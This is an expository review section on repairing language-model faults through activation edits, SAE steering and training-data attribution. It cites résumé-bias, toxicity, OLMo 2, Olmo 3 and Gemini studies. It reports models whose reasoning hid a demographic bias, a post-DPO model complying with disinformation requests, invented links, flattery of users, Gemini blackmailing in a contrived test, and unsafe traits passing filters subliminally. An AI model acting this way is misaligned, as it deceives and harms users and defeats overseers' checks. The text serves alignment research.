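Prompts and fine-tuning don't always work better than interventions on internal features. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés, changed only the signs of a candidate's race or gender, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. When the task description was simple, these instructions kept the racial gap under 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

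They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black and female candidates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal reversed the decision.

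The repair changes the model's activity along directions for race and gender. Karvonen and Marks computed each direction from an unrelated set of synthetic prompts, by subtracting the model's average activity for one group from its average for the other and rescaling the result. At every layer and token, they then set the value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, so every candidate gets the same neutral value. This is essentially the same suppression that Anders and colleagues used on watermarks, but with a different target value.

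The edit brought the gap below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college, or Emory, where removing names from résumés wouldn't have helped. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the directions to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the choice of a neutral value mattered.

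This intervention clearly beat prompting on a realistic problem, but attribution contributed little to its success. The researchers decided in advance to remove race and gender, derived the directions from labeled groups, and edited every layer, so they never scored one part of the model against another. Comparing interview rates had already revealed the bias. The result shows that access to a model's internals can be valuable when the developer already knows the cause. The average acceptance rate in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points, which suggests that the edit worked by targeting those specific directions rather than by disrupting the model generally.

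### Features against simpler methods

In 2025, several careful comparisons found that SAEs performed worse than other methods. One of them, *AxBench*, tested whether different methods could make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Prompting worked best, and even simple baselines beat SAEs.

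Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe on one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe on about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when they read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

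The result concerns detecting harmful requests, but it also matters for repairing models. If no small set of features captures harmful intent, attribution over features has no good target to find. Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for debugging their data. The features showed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But even for this kind of debugging, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

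In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) narrowed the gap in one of these comparisons. They suspected that AxBench had used poorly labeled features, so they matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several topics, steering then came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, though it still trailed prompting. Random features with their standard labels scored about as poorly as AxBench had reported, so better selection and labeling accounted for much of the improvement.

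Their selection also made the task easier because it kept only topics with a well-matched SAE feature. A developer starts with a fault, and the SAE may not have a feature that matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for production.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a case where no such feature turned up. To make a model's confidence match how often it was right, the researchers first ablated 300 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features one at a time, which changed calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average. They then steered with the 50 to 300 features that had looked most helpful, but this didn't improve accuracy or calibration and often made both worse. CORAL, which steers without relying on individual SAE features, improved calibration by more than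 15 points. A more accurate attribution score would probably not have helped, because the researchers chose the features by direct ablation, the measurement that attribution tries to approximate.

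## Correcting the training data that attribution blames

Steering and weight edits act on a model that has already learned a fault. A developer who can retrain the model can also find the training examples that caused the fault and delete them, relabel them, or penalize the model for learning from them.

Correcting the training data that attribution identified has removed most of the invented names from a news summarizer's output, made small language models much less toxic, and undone most of a safety fault in OLMo 2. Standard influence methods did poorly in several of these studies, and in one they did worse than a keyword search. In most of the successful repairs, researchers compared bad outputs with good ones, which removes the credit that examples get for teaching a model ordinary language.

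### Where the influence function comes from

Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize $J(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ examples. To work out what one example $z$ contributes, Kowal and colleagues give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$J_\epsilon(\theta) = J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

Let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ be the weights that minimize this new loss. The influence function follows in three steps:

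1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new weights satisfy $\nabla J(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z) = 0$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss. The weights therefore move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.
3. Multiplying by the gradient of the behavior $f$ gives the effect on that behavior, which is the formula that EK-FAC approximates:

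$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I(z)/n$.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the formula is. Suppose it learns the average of ten numbers, five 0s and five 2s, by minimizing $(\theta - z)^2/2$. Then $\hat\theta = 1$ and $H = 1$, and if $f$ is $\theta$, each 2 has an influence of 1. The formula predicts that deleting one of them lowers $\theta$ by 0.1, and the true drop is 0.11. For all five, the predicted drops add up to 0.5, but $\theta$ falls by 1. The formula identifies the right examples but underestimates the effect of a large deletion by half. Real networks add another source of error, because the derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum.

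### From influence to a probe

The behavior $f$ is usually the probability of one particular bad answer, and that answer may contain much that is unrelated to the fault. Kowal and colleagues describe a misaligned model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When they grouped the influential training examples by SAE feature, the top features for this answer included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

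Concept Influence instead replaces $f$ with $v \cdot a(x)$, the model's activity along a direction $v$ that represents a concept such as "evil", and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. With this change, the top features for the revenge answer concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the bad half of the training data.

Concept Influence is as slow as the original, but Kowal and colleagues show that simple probe scores are rough approximations of it:

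1. Replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which removes the expensive inverse.
2. Do the same with the matrix that describes how a weight change made for the training example carries over to the test prompt. This leaves $-v^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether learning the example would push the model's activity on that example toward the concept.
3. Replace the gradient with the difference between the activity on the training answer $y$ and on the answer $y'$ that the model would have written itself. This score is called the projection difference.
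4. Leave out the model's own answer. The result, the vector filter, is an ordinary probe score.

The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The first two times don't include computing $H^{-1}$.

| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | $-\nabla (v\cdot a)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ | 1,170 s |
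| Projection difference | $v\cdot[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$ | 142 s |
| Vector filter | $v\cdot a(x,y)$ | 57 s |

The shortcuts lose information. For example, the vector filter gives a high score to an "evil" answer that the model would have written anyway, even though training on it would change the model little. The derivation doesn't limit the size of such errors, so the only way to find out whether the shortcut scores are good enough is to retrain.

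Kowal and colleagues removed the training examples that attribution scored highest, retrained, and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic the model's answers were. They used two models and four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or math solutions with mistakes. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. They also trained models on only the highest-scoring examples. With insecure code, this gave an evil score about ten times as high as training on the full dataset, which gave about 1%.

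The scores that take little compute did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behavior the judge was meant to detect. On the math mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behavior. The projection difference was also less reliable than influence functions on these mistakes.

The vector filter did best on a real dataset, though. Fine-tuning a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

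### Invented names in news summaries

Summarization models sometimes mention people who don't appear in the article, often because some of their training summaries do the same. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested whether attribution could find those training summaries.

The researchers first planted errors in the training data for a news summarizer. They changed "England" to "China" in about half of the summaries of articles about England, and did the same with three other pairs of places. The largest group of altered summaries made up 1.2% of the data. BM25, the keyword search formula, found the altered summaries more reliably than both a standard gradient-based influence method and a method that compares internal representations.

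Ladhak and colleagues think one reason is that the usual score answers the wrong question. It finds examples that make the wrong summary more likely, but many of those also make the correct summary more likely, because they teach the model to write about football or to form English sentences. Their own method therefore uses a contrast. A person edits each wrong output just enough to correct it. The researchers then make two copies of the trained model and train one for a few steps on the corrected outputs and the other on the wrong ones. Each training example $z$ gets the score

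$$\text{score}(z) = L(z;\theta_{\text{corrected}}) - L(z;\theta_{\text{wrong}})$$

Suppose a summary that wrongly says "China" has a loss of 5 under the corrected copy and 3 under the other, so its score is 2. A summary about gardening with a loss of 2.5 under both copies gets a score of 0. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the same kind of subtraction to find misaligned features. This score also takes less computation than the usual influence score because it doesn't need a separate gradient for every training example. Finally, the researchers train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, which helps find errors that the raw score misses.

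The method found the planted errors with a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then removed the examples it flagged in two real datasets and retrained. On *New York Times* articles, the number of invented names fell by 70%, compared with 20% for the best existing method. On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions generated from structured data, factual errors fell by 55%, compared with 16%.

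The choice of examples clearly mattered, but a developer might not need attribution to find invented names. Ladhak and colleagues identified the summarizer's errors by looking for names missing from the article, and a developer could run the same check on the training summaries. Their attribution method has a clearer advantage on E2E, where it needed only a few corrected outputs. Other researchers had already written rules to correct that dataset, but only after going through hundreds of examples by hand.

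### Penalizing toxic words instead of removing documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried the standard approach to reducing toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score every document by its influence on toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring documents, and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but made the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, 21% worse. Replacing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged worked better, lowering one of the two toxicity measures by 39% without worsening perplexity.

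Part of the problem is that a web document can contain thousands of tokens, few of them toxic. Suppose an article has 10 abusive words with an influence of 5 each and 990 ordinary words with an influence of −0.05 each. Its total influence is 0.5, the same as that of a harmless 1,000-word article whose words have an influence of 0.0005 each. Deleting the whole article would also remove the 990 useful words.

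IF-Guide changes both the score and the repair. It computes the average gradient for toxic completions, $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$, and for harmless ones, $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$, and scores each token $x_j$ separately:

$$S_j = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x_j)$$

Subtracting the harmless gradient lowers the scores of common words and punctuation. IF-Guide then considers the top 1% of tokens, starts with the documents where they are most concentrated, and adds one neighboring token on each side, until it has selected 2% of all tokens. The model trains on the same documents as before, but with a different loss:

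$$L_{\text{tox}} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j)$$

where $T$ is the set of selected tokens. For ordinary tokens, the loss falls as the model gives them more probability, and for selected tokens it rises. With $\lambda = 0$ the model simply ignores the selected tokens. Coalson and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$.

The table shows results for Pythia-410M. The toxicity column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. The accuracy column gives the share of passages whose last word the model predicted correctly.

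| Repair | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.80 | 47.6% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 21.23 | 51.1% |
| Replace documents flagged by a classifier | 33.4% | 20.60 | 46.4% |
| Penalize text flagged by a classifier | 21.1% | 88.43 | 16.9% |
| Penalize tokens with the highest ordinary influence | 43.4% | 21.04 | 48.1% |
| Ignore IF-Guide's tokens | 26.3% | 20.78 | 48.2% |
| Penalize IF-Guide's tokens | 8.5% | 21.88 | 46.2% |

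Ignoring the selected tokens accounts for 31 of the 49 points of improvement, and penalizing them adds another 18. The choice of tokens mattered a great deal, since applying the same penalty to the tokens with the highest ordinary influence left toxicity at 43.4%. Penalizing the classifier's selections worked badly because the classifier flagged whole passages, so the model also learned to avoid the harmless words in them. A classifier that scored single words might have done much better.

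Some of IF-Guide's lead may come from tuning. Coalson and colleagues searched for its best settings but used published settings for DPO and RAD. RAD, which steers the output with a second model, reached 11.7%. IF-Guide is also sensitive to its settings. When the team added no neighboring tokens, 43% of prompts still produced a toxic completion, and when they added two on each side, 45% did. The same classifier chose the toxic reference texts and graded the results, although IF-Guide still did best, at 24.4%, when graded by a second classifier trained to detect subtler toxicity.

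Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one high-end processor. Using Pythia-160M to compute the scores, along with other savings, cut this to 7.5 hours, and models trained with its selections were about as clean. On average, two scoring models agreed on only 45% of the tokens, compared with the 2% expected by chance. This limited overlap suggests that many different selections work about equally well.

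Larger models lost more fluency. The perplexity of a Llama model with a billion parameters rose from 17.8 to 23.0. When IF-Guide was used to fine-tune models that were already trained, including one with 12 billion parameters, perplexity rose less, by at most 6.5%, and toxicity fell by a factor of at least 3.9 on the measure in the table.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, had the same difficulty with long answers to jailbreak prompts, where harmless filler hid the unsafe part. They had a safety classifier pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked these by hand, and searched for other examples with similar gradients. This found unsafe data somewhat better than the best classifiers, and the retrained models were safer. For gender bias, the outputs were short enough to attribute directly, and the advantage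 was much larger.

### How preference training weakened OLMo 2's refusals

Goodfire studied a fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B between its published pre-DPO and post-DPO versions. In one example, both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the prompt also set a 50-word limit, the pre-DPO version still refused every time, but the post-DPO version complied in 95% of its answers. The fault was stronger in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

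The way Ai2 built the preference data helps explain this. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o graded them. Ai2 used the top-graded answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If the top-graded answer was harmful and the rejected one was a refusal, the pair trained the model to comply.

To find such pairs, Goodfire compared two kinds of difference, both measured in the internal activity of the version from before DPO:

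$$b = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[a(x, y_{\text{after}}) - a(x, y_{\text{before}})\bigr], \qquad d = a(x, y^{+}) - a(x, y^{-})$$

The behavior vector $b$ compares the later version's harmful answer with the earlier version's refusal, averaged over 150 prompts. The data vector $d$ compares the preferred answer $y^+$ in a training pair with the rejected answer $y^-$. A pair ranks higher the more closely its $d$ points in the same direction as $b$. This method resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. As a check, the researchers added $b$ to the earlier version's activity, and that version began to comply with harmful requests, but only those that included a formatting instruction.

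In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, it was the other way around, so the dataset contained contradictory lessons. Goodfire tried three repairs, each followed by a new round of DPO:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%.
- Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced them by 78%, with a small drop in math performance.
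- Removing every pair with an answer from any of four source models reduced them by 84%, with no significant drop in math performance.

The success of swapping supports the idea that many of these pairs were mislabeled. The 84% figure is harder to compare with the others because that repair probably removed far more data. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of all pairs, or some 140,000 instead of 30,000, would include an answer from at least one of the four models. The choice of models still seems to have mattered. Each ranking method selected a different set of four, and the best set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 prompts separately instead of with their average.

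The probe did better than the language-model judge when each removed 30,000 pairs. The judge's rubric doesn't seem to explain the gap, because a second rubric that also scored how well an answer followed the formatting instruction did no better. But a developer who needed to keep most of the data would have done better with the judge or the gradient-based method, which were both ahead of the probe at the smallest removal size. Using the judge would also have avoided the work of building a probe. Filtering and swapping made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

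### Predicting what preference data will teach

All of these repairs begin after someone has noticed a fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find faults before DPO by looking for concepts that are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

They ran an SAE over Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs. They grouped related features into concepts and grouped the pairs by what the answers were about. For each pair $i$ and concept $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be how much more the concept appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. The prediction for a group of pairs $B$ is

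$$\Delta_{B,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i\in B}[u_{i,m}] - \operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

Subtracting the average outside the group removes tendencies common to the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer. A second version groups the pairs by prompt to find lessons that apply only to certain requests.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how the concepts in its answers changed. The first version explained 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the second explained 58%. The lower figure is unsurprising because many groups of prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures may overstate how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts, because the test prompts came from Dolci and the same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements.

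At least one prediction also held up on separate tests. The analysis found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, often presented as fiction, and after DPO the model did worse on standard safety benchmarks. The analysis also found something few people would think to test for, a group of pairs about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answer contained the scene and the rejected one was a refusal, and the trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

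Goodfire has a commercial interest in both this study and the one on OLMo 2, because it is building its data tools into Silico, a platform for companies that train models. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the announcement of the newer work, argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what another model will learn, while Goodfire's method can measure it. The announcement doesn't test that claim. Ai2 (2026) has published a favorable account of the work, which describes Goodfire's experiments but doesn't repeat them. Other researchers could repeat them, since Ai2 has released the data, the training recipes and the intermediate versions of its models.

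### Changing the reward instead of the data

Finding the pairs responsible for the weaker safeguards made it possible to remove them, but Bhalla and colleagues got better results by changing the reward that DPO implicitly optimizes:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept. Suppose the data give a harmful answer a reward of 3 and a refusal a reward of 2. If the harmful answer scores 1 for compliance and the refusal scores 0, then $\lambda = 2$ lowers the harmful answer's reward to 1, and the refusal wins.

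The researchers tested this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping much of the general improvement from DPO. The researchers say it worked better than filtering because filtering can only prevent a model from learning something, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can push it the other way. Steering the model during training was less effective, and adding a prompt that asked for the unwanted behavior during training gave no consistent benefit.

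Analyzing the data helped less with this repair than with the diagnosis. Ordinary safety benchmarks would have shown that the safeguards were weaker, and a developer who knows this can build a score for refusal without knowing which pairs caused the problem.

### Invented links and flattery about physics

Attribution was more useful for finding narrow faults, but those were also the hardest to fix. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B added many more links, nearly all of them invented, when people asked for help with sensitive topics. It also began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. General sycophancy tests showed little change, so a developer relying on them would have missed this behavior.

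Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs on these two faults, on the strange fan fiction, and on the model's new ability to recognize which benchmark a question came from. They report only the most successful repair for each behavior, which should make the results look as good as possible. On average the repairs reduced all four behaviors, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Goodfire acknowledges that it couldn't fully fix the links or the flattery, and suggests rewriting the data or using other kinds of training.

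The researchers think this happens because these behaviors combine several concepts. A repair for flattery about physics, for example, has to distinguish it from ordinary politeness and ordinary physics. In a simpler experiment that supports this explanation, they tried to reduce only bold text or only emojis, and the other kinds of formatting usually became rarer too.

Bhalla and colleagues searched the preference data for the fan fiction stories and removed the ones they found, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write them. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model was trained on before DPO. They suspect that preference pairs rewarding other fan fiction strengthened what the model had already learned. If so, removing every offending pair would not have been enough, because the remaining pairs would still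 have strengthened the behavior.

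## When removing the blamed training data changes nothing

Behavior far more ordinary than the fan fiction can also survive the removal of the training examples that seem to cause it. Rosser and Lee took the methods from their test with planted financial advice and applied them to realistic fine-tuning data. Removing the highest-scoring examples usually had no more effect than removing random ones.

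When removing the blamed data changes nothing, the most likely reason is that many other parts of the data can each produce the same behavior. Replacing the answers in a well-chosen part has sometimes worked where deleting that part failed. Influence scores also have flaws, but these can't be the main explanation, because methods that don't use influence failed too.

### Seven behaviors in Olmo 3

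Repeating Olmo 3's full fine-tuning for every test would have cost too much, so Rosser and Lee ran a smaller version. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on math, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's own data.

The experiment covered seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's views, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. A language model graded the answers to 100 questions for each behavior.

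The probe, the judge, the activation method and EK-FAC each ranked all the examples for each behavior. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10%, retrained, and compared the result with removing a random 10%. They repeated this with 25%. Targeted removal clearly reduced refusals, and the probe and the judge worked best. For the other behaviors, it generally did no better than random removal.

About 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples should have been plenty to eliminate them, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. (A keyword search that deleted exactly those 50 would be a useful extra control, because the published results don't show how many of them each ranking caught.)

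The probe seemed to succeed with ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior too. For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee removed increasing amounts of data, but the behavior declined just as fast when they removed data at random. Part of such a decline may come from shorter training, because deleting data while keeping the number of passes fixed also reduces the number of training steps, as *LoRIF* points out.

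Next, they fine-tuned the model on programming problems alone. All the behaviors except refusal still appeared, including the liberal lean, though bold text and the validation of feelings were less prominent. When they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned. Refusal seems to depend on a particular kind of example. This may explain why deletion worked for refusal, and why removing or swapping mislabeled preference pairs worked for OLMo 2.

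Finally, they kept every example but deleted the asterisks that mark bold text. The retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This is the hardest result to explain, because the model had trained on thousands of answers without bold.

### Doubts about the starting gap

A commenter on the post tried to repeat the bold text experiment with Claude's help and got a different result. Removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of bold. The commenter believed that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding examples, although the post describes changing all the training data.

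In the original experiment, 29% of answers had bold text before fine-tuning and 96% had it afterward. The reader also measured the rate before fine-tuning, using a chat format, and got 69%, perhaps because the questions were different. If that figure is right, fine-tuning added about 27 points instead of 67, so changing the data could remove much less. The reader cautioned that this quick replication could be wrong in subtle ways and asked for the code. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the bold text result is weak evidence.

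The other behaviors raise a similar doubt, because the mid-trained model often loses track of the question. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% for the small fine-tuned version and 98% for Ai2's published model. When Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", the mid-trained model moved closer to the fine-tuned one on most behaviors, and for some the gap disappeared. Much of what looked like a newly learned political lean or habit may therefore have been a newly learned ability to answer questions.

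Another commenter noted that Olmo's mid-training data already resembles its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee had partly addressed this by repeating some tests on the model from before mid-training. That model needed four times as much training to act as an assistant, and it then showed mostly the same behaviors. Deletion worked somewhat better on it, especially for validating feelings, but the models that showed less of a behavior were often also worse assistants. Rosser and Lee accepted another objection, that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

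### Swapping the answers

Google DeepMind studied three traits of its Gemini models: expressing distress when a user keeps insisting that the model is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Filtering examples of distress out of Gemini's own fine-tuning data had not removed the distress, so the researchers tried changing who wrote the answers.

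They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers. One was Ai2's original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, so only the answers differed.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with Ai2's. With the other two teachers, the new model's scores on these traits roughly followed the teacher's. The answers therefore account for most of the difference in both traits. Distress, however, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, regardless of which model had written the answers.

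To narrow down the cause of date confusion, the researchers picked out the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's answer or Ai2's mentioned a date. They trained on several combinations:

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Ai2 | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Present |
| Gemini | Ai2 | Present |
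| None (prompts dropped) | Ai2 | Absent |

Gemini's answers to the date prompts were sufficient to cause the trait but not necessary, because its other answers also caused it. Swapping the answers to the date prompts worked and dropping the prompts didn't, presumably because swapping gave the model hundreds of examples of a different response to dates, while dropping left it to generalize from Gemini's other answers.

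The choice of prompts clearly mattered for date confusion. When the researchers swapped answers at random, the trait changed smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, so swapping a random 7% would have done little. None of the other sets they tried had more effect than expected for its size.

For blackmail, 540 prompts involving role-play gave the same pattern as in the table. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a scenario. The evidence for this is weaker, because almost every set of prompts affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused was enough to increase blackmail.

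Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they selected examples by influence score. In four small models, they took the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that scored highest for influence on whether the model declines unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers, either to decline or to attempt a reply, changed the behavior as intended, and more than rewriting random examples did. Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deletion and reweighting, but here they were more useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

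### Why redundant causes get low scores

Suppose that a behavior appears at full strength if at least 2,000 training examples support it, and is proportionally weaker with fewer. With $m$ supporting examples, its strength is

$$B(m) = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{2000}\right)$$

Now suppose that 20,000 of the 25,000 examples support it.

| Supporting examples removed | Supporting examples left | Strength of the behavior |
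|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,999 | 1 |
| 6,250 (25% of the data) | 13,750 | 1 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

An influence score measures how much the model's behavior would change if one example counted slightly less in training. Here that effect is zero for every example, so any ranking of the examples is just noise. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't help someone who planned to remove only a quarter of the data, because the remaining examples would still produce the behavior. Similarly, when a developer ablates an attention head, backup heads take over.

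Google DeepMind makes the same point about attribution in general. Estimating the effect of removing a few examples makes sense when the behavior depends on those examples, but not when any large enough subset of the data will produce it. Another advantage of swapping answers is that a researcher can replace nearly all of them and keep the same prompts, whereas deleting nearly all the data leaves a small set that the model may overfit.

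Redundancy causes errors even without such a sharp threshold. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for this. Their estimate of how much $f$ changes when a group $S$ is missing from the training data is

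$$\hat I(S) = \frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{i\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $H_f$ is the curvature of $f$. The first term is the usual sum of individual influences. The second grows when the examples push the model in similar directions.

For example, suppose ten near-identical documents state the same fact, and let $f$ be the model's loss on that fact. The model fits the fact so well that the gradient of $f$ is zero. If removing one document raises the loss by 0.01, removing all ten moves the weights ten times as far and raises the loss by $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$. The usual sum of influence scores predicts no change in either case.

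In tests on six combinations of dataset and small model, the new estimate matched the results of retraining substantially better. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, and it gave the best results on five of seven tasks. Choosing by ordinary influence did worse there than choosing at random. But the extra term wouldn't help in the 2,000-example case, because the slope and the curvature are both zero.

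### Where the other causes might come from

Redundancy explains why deletion fails, but not what the remaining examples have in common. They may contain traces of the trait that are too mild for a filter to catch. For example, an answer might contain some hesitation about a date but no open doubt. The smooth change in date confusion fits this idea, and Google DeepMind couldn't rule it out. It explains the Olmo 3 result less naturally, because answers to programming problems seem unlikely to contain even mild traces of a liberal lean.

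Commenters on Rosser and Lee's post disagreed about how subtle such traces can be. One had worked on "phantom transfer", in which a preference, such as one for Catholicism, persists after the removal of every example that seems likely to cause it. This commenter thought the data strengthened a character with that preference. A member of Rosser and Lee's team suspected instead that an expert on Catholicism would notice a slight bias in every document.

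The signal that produces a behavior might also be unrelated to the meaning of the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up its traits even after a filter has removed every visible sign of them, as long as both started from the same base model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that the filtered text still had a distinctive style. But control models wrote in the same style without passing on the trait in longer conversations, so the style could not be what specifically carried it. The paper suggests that there "may be nothing to localize", because training on a model's output may simply move the new model's weights toward that model's.

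The hidden-signal explanation fits the Gemini and Olmo results poorly, though it remains possible. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models. Other companies' models wrote the answers for Olmo 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

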